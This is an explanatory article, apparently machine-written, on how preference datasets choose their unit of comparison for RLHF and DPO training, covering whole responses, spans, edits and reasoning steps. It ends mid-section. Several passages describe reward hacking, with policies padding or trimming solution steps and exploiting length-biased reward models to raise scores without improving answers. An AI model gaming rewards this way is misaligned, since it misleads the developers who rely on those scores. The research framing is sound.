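# Choosing the unit of comparison in preference datasets, from whole responses to spans

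## What a unit of comparison is

A preference dataset is a collection of judgments about a language model's outputs, which developers use to train the model towards outputs that people prefer. The judges may be paid annotators, ordinary users or other language models. The unit of comparison is the piece of text that each judgment is about, such as a complete answer, one step of a worked solution, a sentence, a phrase that the annotator highlights, or a correction that the annotator writes. The dataset's builders have to choose a unit before labelling starts, because the instructions, the annotation software and the training code all depend on it.

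Developers collect judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can recognise one. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The usual unit is the whole response, so an annotator reads two complete answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This task is easy to explain, but the verdict doesn't record which sentence decided it. Smaller units are attempts to capture that information.

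### From judgments to a trained model

The policy, which is the language model in training, produces two responses to a prompt $x$, and an annotator picks one. The dataset stores the result as a row $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $y_w$ (for "win") is the preferred response and $y_l$ (for "lose") is the rejected one. The preference is only relative. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong and that a model can still learn from the pair.

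Developers can use these rows to improve the policy in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. They then adjust the policy so that its responses score higher. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the policy directly on the pairs.

Both usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and that the annotator's choice is a noisy reflection of the two scores:

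$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so we can infer only the difference between the scores from comparisons, not how good either response is in absolute terms.

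The reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, learns scores that make the recorded choices probable. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over its rows. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. If the preferred response leads by two points the cost falls to 0.13, and if it trails by two points the cost is 2.13.

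Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into kinds of text absent from the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores mean little.

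Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The policy that maximises the objective above has an exact form, and solving that form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant. It is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves the DPO loss, again an average over the rows of the dataset:

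$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the probability that the policy now assigns to response $y$ divided by the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response, and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the frozen copy. In theory the two routes share an optimum, though *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats that result as depending on an implicit assumption that can fail.

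The training recipes that use these formulas have become more complex. Lambert describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, as the standard early case. OpenAI trained its reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. By 2026 the leading models went through many rounds of training. Training now combines human and machine preferences with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches or a test passes.

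### One answer, labelled four ways

Suppose a user asks what the Suez Canal is, who built it, when it opened and how long it is. The policy answers in six sentences:

1. The Suez Canal is an artificial waterway in Egypt.
2. It connects the Mediterranean Sea with the Red Sea.
3. It opened to shipping in 1896.
4. The French diplomat Ferdinand de Lesseps led the company that built it.
5. Cairo, the Egyptian capital, has several well-known museums.
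6. Ships use the canal to avoid the long voyage around Africa.

The canal opened in 1869, so sentence 3 is false. Sentence 5 is true but irrelevant. The answer also omits the canal's length, about 193 kilometres.

A whole-response comparison needs a second answer. For example, the annotator might prefer one that gives the right date and the length but does not mention who built the canal. The other three kinds of label need only the first answer.

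| Unit | What the dataset records | Trace of the missing length |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response comparison | The second answer is better | Mixed into the verdict |
| Sentence labels | Sentence 3 false, sentence 5 irrelevant, the other four fine | None |
| Span labels | "1896" false; all of sentence 5 irrelevant | None |
| Edit | "1896" becomes "1869"; sentence 5 goes; a new sentence gives the length | The new sentence |

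The comparison yields one bit. Another annotator might pick the first answer because it names de Lesseps, and that record would omit the reason too. Sentence labels locate both faults. Span labels, which attach to a stretch of text of any length, narrow the first fault to a single number. The edit also supplies the right date and produces an edit pair, with the original answer as the rejected response and the revised one as the preferred. But if the annotator also rewords sentence 2 out of habit, the pair marks that change as an improvement too.

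The missing length is harder to label because there are no words to highlight. An annotator could attach the complaint to sentence 6, where the answer stops, but that would penalise a true and useful sentence. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had the same problem in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They applied the label "missing information" only to the answer as a whole, and asked annotators to mark the sentences in the reference passages that held the missing facts. An omission can be located in the source material or in a corrected version, but not in the faulty answer, so a dataset of span labels alone cannot record it.

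### Steps in a worked solution

Mathematics and code suggest another unit, because a solution comes in steps and each step depends on the ones before it. Take a small problem. Mia buys four pens at 3 dollars each and a notebook at 5 dollars, and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? The model writes:

1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. With the notebook, the total is 12 + 5 = 18 dollars.
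3. The change is 20 − 18 = 2 dollars.

The right answer is 3 dollars. An outcome label only marks the solution as wrong. Step labels mark step 1 as correct and step 2 as incorrect, and a neutral label is available for steps that fit neither. PRM800K, a public dataset of human labels on mathematics solutions, has this form. Step 3 subtracts correctly but reaches a false conclusion, so two careful annotators could label it differently unless the instructions specify whether a step inherits earlier mistakes.

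Suppose the model makes another error in step 3 and writes 20 − 18 = 3. The final answer is now right, so an outcome label marks the whole solution correct, including both errors. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check on the final answer gives the same score to a careful deduction and to a guess with invented reasoning.

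An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Ranking complete solutions with a process reward model also requires an aggregation rule, which combines the step scores into a single number, such as their product or minimum.

### What the annotator reads, what they judge and where the reward lands

It would be natural to assume that the annotator reads, judges and rewards the same piece of text. Often these are three different pieces.

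In chat data, an annotator may read a conversation of ten turns and judge only the last reply. Lambert notes that the training code then masks the earlier turns, so they do not contribute to the loss. The judgment covers the full reply, but in standard RLHF, as Wu and colleagues describe it, only the final token (the last word or word fragment the model generates) receives the reward. All other tokens get zero, apart from the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

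Outcome reward models, by contrast, learn from one label for a complete solution, given by an annotator or an automatic check. In the usual version, which Lambert describes, the training code copies that label onto every token. With Mia's change, every token of the correct first step therefore gets the target "wrong". A process reward model has targets only at the ends of steps. In QA-Feedback, the dataset of Wu and colleagues, annotators read a question, reference passages and an answer, and highlight spans of any length. The reward applies to a clause, a sentence or the entire answer, depending on the type of error.

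DPO has no explicit reward to place, but the same issue arises in its gradient. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ everything before it. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update multiplies the whole pair by a single weight, which is large when the policy currently ranks the two responses the wrong way round. So if the six-sentence answer about the canal is the rejected one, training pushes down the true sentence about de Lesseps with the same weight as the false date. Over thousands of pairs this may average out, since true sentences should turn up more often on the winning side. It takes many pairs to learn that way what a single mark on "1896" would have told the algorithm at once.

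Credit assignment means working out which parts of an output earned or lost the reward. A coarse label leaves nearly all of this to the training algorithm, and some algorithms do very little of it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training on verifiable rewards, scores each response against others to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, calls this crude but workable for shorter outputs. But outputs have become long, and the survey cites averages of about 23,000 tokens for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics and about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns for software agents in one set-up. In a failed agent run of that length, one wrong action at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

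The alternative is a dense reward, which arrives at many points in the output. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates how much credit an agent's action deserves from how to divide that credit among the action's tokens. If the loss averages over all tokens, two actions with equal credit can have very different effects because one is longer. Similarly, an equal penalty on each token of a faulty span would make the irrelevant sentence about Cairo count several times as much as the false date, though most readers would consider the date the worse fault.

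### Cost, label noise and resistance to reward hacking

A team choosing a unit has to weigh how much the labels cost, how noisy they are, and how well the resulting reward resists hacking.

The first cost is annotators' time. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about 500,000 dollars. A finer unit usually requires more marks on each answer but also yields more information, so the price of a given improvement in the trained model is a better guide than the price of a single label. That price should include computing. When Wu and colleagues rewarded each sentence for being free of toxic language, they had to query the scoring model once per sentence instead of once per output.

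Label noise means labels that differ from the judgment a careful annotator would give. Nobody can observe that judgment for a whole dataset, so teams give the same items to two annotators and measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often the two give the same label. The raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose annotators A and B each check 100 sentences for errors:

| | B: error | B: no error | Total |
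|---|---|---|---|
| A: error | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| A: no error | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 90 sentences, so the observed agreement is $p_o = 0.90$. But most sentences are fine, and two people who labelled at random, each keeping to their own rate of finding errors, would also agree most of the time. Their expected agreement is

$$p_e = 0.10 \times 0.12 + 0.90 \times 0.88 = 0.804$$

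Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually fill:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.804}{1 - 0.804} \approx 0.49$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) describe two obstetricians who agree on only 85% of 20 fetal heart traces but still reach a kappa of 0.69, because abnormal traces were common in that sample. They also recommend looking at each category separately. Here A and B marked an average of 11 errors each and agreed on 6, or 55%, compared with 94% for the clean sentences. The 55% is more informative for a dataset meant to find errors.

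The unit directly affects how often annotators agree. If one annotator highlights "1896" and another highlights all of sentence 3, they disagree about the span but agree about the sentence. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern in their data and chose their reward units accordingly. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. If neither annotator looks up the date, both will pass sentence 3, and their matching labels will count as agreement when kappa is calculated.

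Reward hacking is raising the reward without doing better at what the developers wanted to measure. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a stand-in reward as hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If its reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though it still ignores the kitchen.

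Sentence labels ignore omissions in much the same way, and on the canal question this does allow a reversal. Six true sentences that omit the canal's length outscore an answer that gives the length but gets one minor detail wrong, though a user who asked for the length may well prefer the second answer. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, over all stochastic policies, a stand-in reward is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. No unit of comparison will meet that standard, which they themselves call conservative. Units can still differ in how easily training finds a reversal and how much damage the reversal does. With reward models for mathematics, policies have found reversals in both directions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that some policies pad their solutions with correct but unnecessary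 steps and others cut them to very few steps, in each case without getting more answers right.

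## Comparing whole responses

A team that collects whole-response comparisons has to choose prompts, sample answers, ask annotators which answer they prefer, decide how to handle ties and check the results. These decisions affect how often annotators agree and what a model can learn from their choices.

### From a prompt to a recorded choice

OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers trying out its models in a web interface. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company removed near-duplicates and capped each user at 200 prompts, which stops a few heavy users from dominating the data. NVIDIA drew on public logs of real chatbot conversations for HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, which Lambert lists as the largest recent releases of human preference data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues balanced the newer dataset's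 prompts by topic, complexity and language (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025).

The simplest design is to sample two answers per prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic did this for its HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from the one they picked. NVIDIA instead generated each pair with two different models from a pool of 17.

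OpenAI showed its contractors between four and nine answers to each prompt and asked them to rank the answers. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. These comparisons overlap heavily because each answer appears in $K-1$ of them. When OpenAI shuffled them into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so the team kept all comparisons from one prompt in the same training batch. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the common designs as labelling one pair per prompt or labelling all pairs among a few answers.

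Instructions to annotators range from almost none to many pages. Anthropic let crowdworkers apply their own idea of "helpful" and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. NVIDIA's annotators could use a search engine but not AI tools, and had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

For quality control, NVIDIA collects three to five independent judgments per pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). It keeps the three closest together, discards the pair if those three span more than two points, and rounds their mean. Suppose four annotators compare the two answers about the Suez Canal and give +2, +2, +1 and −2. NVIDIA drops the −2 and records the pair as +2. The annotator who gave −2 may have had a good reason, such as the missing name of the canal's builder,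 but the final score doesn't reflect it.

### Ties and strength ratings

Two responses can be equally good, and datasets differ in whether annotators may record a tie. HH-RLHF used an eight-point scale with no midpoint. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) also barred ties, to discourage noncommittal ratings and make annotators look harder at small differences. Annotators could avoid choosing only by marking "neither response is valid", an option for pairs too poor to judge. Even so, 22% of the pairs had an average preference of zero because annotators had favored opposite responses, and the team excluded these pairs from training.

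When ties are allowed, annotators disagree about what counts as one. In a study with five annotators and 120 pairs, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that in 63% of disagreements, one annotator marked a tie and the other picked a response. Where both picked a response, kappa averaged 0.68. Forcing a choice avoids disagreement over ties but produces some near-random labels. Allowing ties keeps those labels out of the data but makes raw agreement figures hard to compare across studies.

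Strength ratings help identify unreliable labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their judgments after three days. They chose the same response again in 73.9% of the comparisons they had first marked "much better", but in only 58.6% of those marked "slightly better", where chance would give about 50%. The sample is small, at 75 comparisons, but the result supports Anthropic's decision to drop every comparison marked with the weakest preference.

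Anthropic made no other use of strength. A reward model can also learn from it directly. Write $\Delta$ for the preferred answer's lead in reward and $m$ for the annotators' strength rating of 1, 2 or 3. The HelpSteer2-Preference team compared the usual loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, with two variants:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

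For a "much better" pair ($m=3$) with a lead of two points, the usual loss is 0.13, the margin loss 1.31 and the scaled loss 0.38. The margin loss stays high until the lead exceeds the rating, while the scaled loss counts the pair as if it appeared three times in the dataset. On RewardBench, a set of pairs with known better answers, the scaled version reached 92.7% accuracy and the other two 91.5%. The gain is modest, and the same group later called the benchmark saturated.

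Strength ratings also depend on who collects them, so a "+2" from one workforce may not be equivalent to a "+2" from another. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from the vendor Scale AI mostly gave clear preferences, while ratings from a second vendor, Translated, clustered near zero. The vendors may have trained people differently, or Translated's prompts may have been easier.

### The main datasets

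MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes in detail, combines many of these options and also records how long each annotator took. More recent collections tend to focus on a particular use. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had people judge answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, with and without access to personal details about them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected expert comparisons of long research reports.

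| Dataset | Size | Annotators | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors | Rank four to nine answers |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers | Pick the more helpful of two replies or, in a separate set, the more harmful |
| MultiPref (2024) | 10,461 pairs | Two experts and two crowdworkers per pair | Pick one or call a tie; mark strength; judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately |
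| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 7,118 pairs after filtering | Three to five per pair | Rate each answer on five attributes, then pick one with strength and reason |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | Three to five per pair, with specialists for science, code and languages | Pick one with strength and reason |
| Research reports (2026) | 5,651 pairs | Three experts per pair | Pick the better report |
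| Personal-memory answers (2026) | 821 judgments after filtering | 87 users | Pick one on a five-point scale with a tie |

Published costs are rare. Participants in the personal-memory study earned 14 dollars an hour for a session of about half an hour. The 87 participants produced 821 usable judgments, so each judgment cost roughly 75 cents before platform fees. Specialists cost more, as does labelling each pair several times. HelpSteer3-Preference needed at least 121,000 judgments for its 40,476 pairs. Lambert describes a typical vendor contract as about six weeks of weekly deliveries, with much of the early data useful only for calibration. A team cannot simply stockpile comparisons for later, because the answers should come from the current model or a closely related one.

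Language models are cheaper labellers than people, but they have their own biases. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) tested three models as judges and found that they agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 80% of the time. A panel of such judges can therefore look more reliable than it is. All three also favoured the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time although the order was random.

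### How often annotators agree

The published figures come from very different study designs. Some compare annotators with each other, others compare annotators with researchers, and some cover only the labels kept after filtering. The earliest figure below is from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's study of summaries, and the lowest is from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive.

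| Material | Design | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Screened contractors with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened contractors with each other | 77.3% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers with Anthropic's researchers | About 63% |
| MultiPref | Ties allowed, no filtering | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Before filtering | Weighted kappa 0.489 |
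| HelpSteer2-Preference | After filtering | Weighted kappa 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | After filtering | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
| Research reports | Three experts per pair | 71.4%; Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| Persuasive arguments | Crowd annotators with each other | 56.0% |
| Personal-memory answers | Same person three days later | 68.0% |

Weighted kappa counts a large disagreement, such as −3 against +3, much more heavily than a small one. Fleiss' kappa extends the chance correction to more than two annotators.

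Kappa rises from 0.489 to 0.878 in HelpSteer2-Preference because disagreements were removed by keeping only the three closest judgments. This filtering would raise kappa even if everyone had answered at random. The filtered figure measures how consistent the released labels are, while the unfiltered figure is a better guide to how hard people find the task when planning a new collection. Even unfiltered kappa depends on the mix of cases. When two annotators checked 200 pairs for *PairPref* (2026), one accepted all of them and the other accepted all but one, which gives 99.5% agreement but a kappa of zero.

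Agreement also depends on how difficult the pairs are to compare. In OpenAI's summary study, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where one model had written both summaries, and on about 80% of the easiest. After discussing the cases, they agreed on about 95%. Using the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the labels. That ceiling is probably too low. Suppose each expert independently matches the consensus with probability $p$. Two experts then agree with probability

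$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is about 0.71 when $p = 0.83$. A model that always gave the consensus answer would match a single expert 83% of the time, not 71%. The persuasion study has an example of this. Two people agreed on only 56.0% of the pairs, yet a language model matched the human majority on 72.0%.

### When each answer is better in some respects

Agreement is easy when one answer is better in every way. Let $d_k$ be the first answer's lead on quality $k$, such as accuracy or brevity, and let $w_{ik}$ be the weight that annotator $i$ gives to that quality. The annotator prefers the first answer when

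$$\sum_k w_{ik}\, d_k > 0$$

If the first answer is better on every criterion, everybody prefers it, however they weight the criteria. If each answer is better on some criteria, the preference depends on the weights, so two people can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. The two canal answers are an example, since each is better on different facts.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) compared two ways of asking crowdworkers to judge whole responses. When they gave one overall preference, they agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

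*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. Formatting and underspecified prompts were also common causes. For example, when a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described such a server and the other imitated its command prompt. Reward models trained on majority votes gave the two answers in these disputed pairs about as large a difference in score as they gave answers in pairs on which all annotators agreed.

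Differences in taste explain only some of the disagreement, because people also disagree with themselves. In the personal-memory study, annotators' repeat judgments matched their earlier ones 68.0% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many recorded judgments are opinions people construct on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing those annotators should have changed far fewer verdicts. Adding annotators averages out random errors but doesn't correct a bias they share.

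### What the whole response captures, and what can mislead

Despite the noise, whole-response comparison lets annotators judge the answer as the user would receive it, which no smaller unit fully allows. They can penalize omissions and contradictions, as when a travel plan recommends the train in its first paragraph and assumes a car in its fourth, although each paragraph is fine alone. They can also judge the order of the response and its overall tone, since a condolence letter can sound cold even when every sentence is acceptable.

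Annotators also don't need a list of error types. Any such list leaves something out, and dataset builders often discover the omission only after the labels arrive. Direct comparison can also capture differences that separate ratings miss. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had received the same helpfulness score.

Because nothing restricts what annotators may consider when they compare whole responses, length or formatting can decide the label, and reward models then learn the same bias. Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested their reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with versions containing a deliberate error, sometimes of a single word. The model trained on their English data scored the correct answer higher 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise. The figure fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was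 longer, and to 54.9% when it also had headings and lists. The model trained on their multilingual data fell only from 84.7% to 78.3% against longer wrong answers, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the data. A policy trained against a length-biased reward model can raise its score by writing longer responses.

Some teams filter response pairs by length before training. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese language-model project, discarded any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This prevents large length differences from deciding labels, but it also removes pairs in which the longer answer was better because it contained something useful.

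### Which pairs to train on

When a model or a person has scored several answers to each prompt, the team must choose which two to pair. The LLM-jp-4 developers sampled four answers, scored them with another language model and paired the best with the worst. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and at least two points higher than the worst.

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that pairs with a moderate score gap between the two answers trained a model better than pairs with a small or large gap. They had a language model score answers from 0 to 9, then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs with different gaps, keeping the number of pairs balanced. Averaged over several benchmarks, results for gaps of two or three points were 1.29 points higher than for a gap of one and 5.42 higher than for gaps of four or more. They suggest that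 small gaps are noisy and that the model learns only obvious distinctions from large ones. The level of the scores mattered more than the gap. Pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 beat pairs where it scored 6 or less by 9.35 points.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about gaps. They collected answers from 30 models and compared nine ways of choosing a pair. One method, which pairs an answer likely to score high with one likely to score low, improved the trained model by 12.7 points on average. Random pairs improved it by 4.6 points, and a method that tends to select two strong answers improved it by 2.3. Their best methods needed about a sixth of the usual data.

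*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) could partly reconcile these findings. It argues that the quality of the preferred answer limits what DPO can achieve, and that wide gaps help mainly because they tend to come with better preferred answers. Melikidze and colleagues' successful methods did keep the preferred answers strong. But *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) shows that strong answers aren't strictly necessary. In that study, training an 8-billion-parameter model on preferred answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, paired with still weaker ones, worked as well as training it on a much more expensive dataset.

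The most recent result suggests that the exact threshold may matter little. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) varied the minimum gap from one to five points in an iterative method that uses the DPO loss. The win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.60% and 38.99%, although the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. Because the gap and the number of pairs changed together, the experiment can't show whether each wide-gap pair was far more useful or most of the extra pairs added nothing.

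These studies used machine scores and mostly DPO, so they don't establish the best gap for human labels. A sensible starting point is to drop near-ties, keep the preferred answers strong, and test the threshold rather than copy one from these studies. He et al. found that mixing the policy's own answers with those of other models helped, but performance collapsed when all the preferred answers came from other models and all the rejected ones from the policy.

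The best way to choose pairs also depends on what the data is for. Melikidze and colleagues' best selection rule for DPO always paired answers from the same two models, one large and one small. A reward model trained on those pairs was much worse than one trained on random pairs, probably because a reward model has to score a wider variety of text.

### Finer scales and rubrics are not finer units

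When annotators rate a complete answer on a seven-point scale or against a checklist of ten criteria, the unit of comparison is still the whole response. Both methods record more information than a simple choice, and both are sometimes called "fine-grained feedback".

A finer scale adds information about degree. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 people 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale and tried to predict the spread of opinion in a larger group from a few respondents. To reach the same accuracy as simple averaging, a trained predictor needed about 54% fewer respondents with 11-point answers and about 44% fewer with five-point answers, but it had almost no advantage with yes-or-no answers. This suggests that a team that collects ratings on a fine scale and then just averages them loses some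 of the scale's benefit, although the questions were about opinions, not model outputs, so the savings may not carry over.

A rubric, a written set of criteria, adds information about reasons. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ its weight. For the canal question a rubric might give 3 points for the right opening date, 2 for the length, 2 for the builder and 1 for leaving out irrelevant material. The first answer earns 2 of the 8 points and the second earns 6. Unlike span labels, the rubric registers the missing length, and an annotator who cares more about the builder can now dispute a weight. But the training algorithm still receives one number for the full answer. The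 rubric records that the date is wrong without marking "1896" as the place.

The number of criteria and the size of the text unit are separate choices. A team can apply one criterion to every sentence or ten criteria to a whole answer. More criteria don't reliably help. In He and colleagues' experiments, adding task-specific guidelines to a machine judge's pairwise prompt lowered the trained model's average score from 41.23 to 40.33. Asking the judge to score each answer on its own gave 43.45.

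Several projects combine criteria with an overall choice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) has annotators score each answer for factual grounding, safety and format before comparing the answers side by side. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model proposed criteria from examples of people's choices, and a regression on 291 compared pairs estimated each criterion's weight. The resulting model predicted 72.8% of users' clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge directly. The sample is small for estimating a dozen weights, but the approach recovers some of the reasons behind whole-response labels without asking annotators to mark any text.

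## Having people label reasoning steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, annotators can judge the steps as well as the final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared these two kinds of feedback on the same problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of solutions with correct answers in which annotators find at least one wrong step. For example, one problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and correctly answers 12.

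| Policy learned from | Method of choosing among 96 samples | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

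Final-answer error hardly depends on the kind of feedback, but the policy that learned from final answers makes many more reasoning errors. Most of that gap does not come from step labels, because the process feedback in the second row consists of worked solutions that people wrote and the model imitated. Only the last row uses human step labels, and the fair comparison is with the row above it, where the same policy has an outcome reward model. Between those two rows, trace error falls from 4.4% to 3.5%. Annotators checked 200 solutions per model, and the 0.9-point difference is well within the range that the 3.5% figure covers, from 0.5% if both annotators must see a mistake to 6.5% if one is enough.

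The process reward model learned from 1,560 labelled solutions, far fewer than the outcome reward model, which had 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems. Although the outcome model was trained only on whether the final answer was right, its predictions for individual steps matched that target 77% of the time and the human step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

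### How OpenAI built PRM800K

OpenAI then collected step labels on a much larger scale and on harder problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which covers solutions to competition problems from MATH. OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 to write one step per line, so every line break marks the end of a step.

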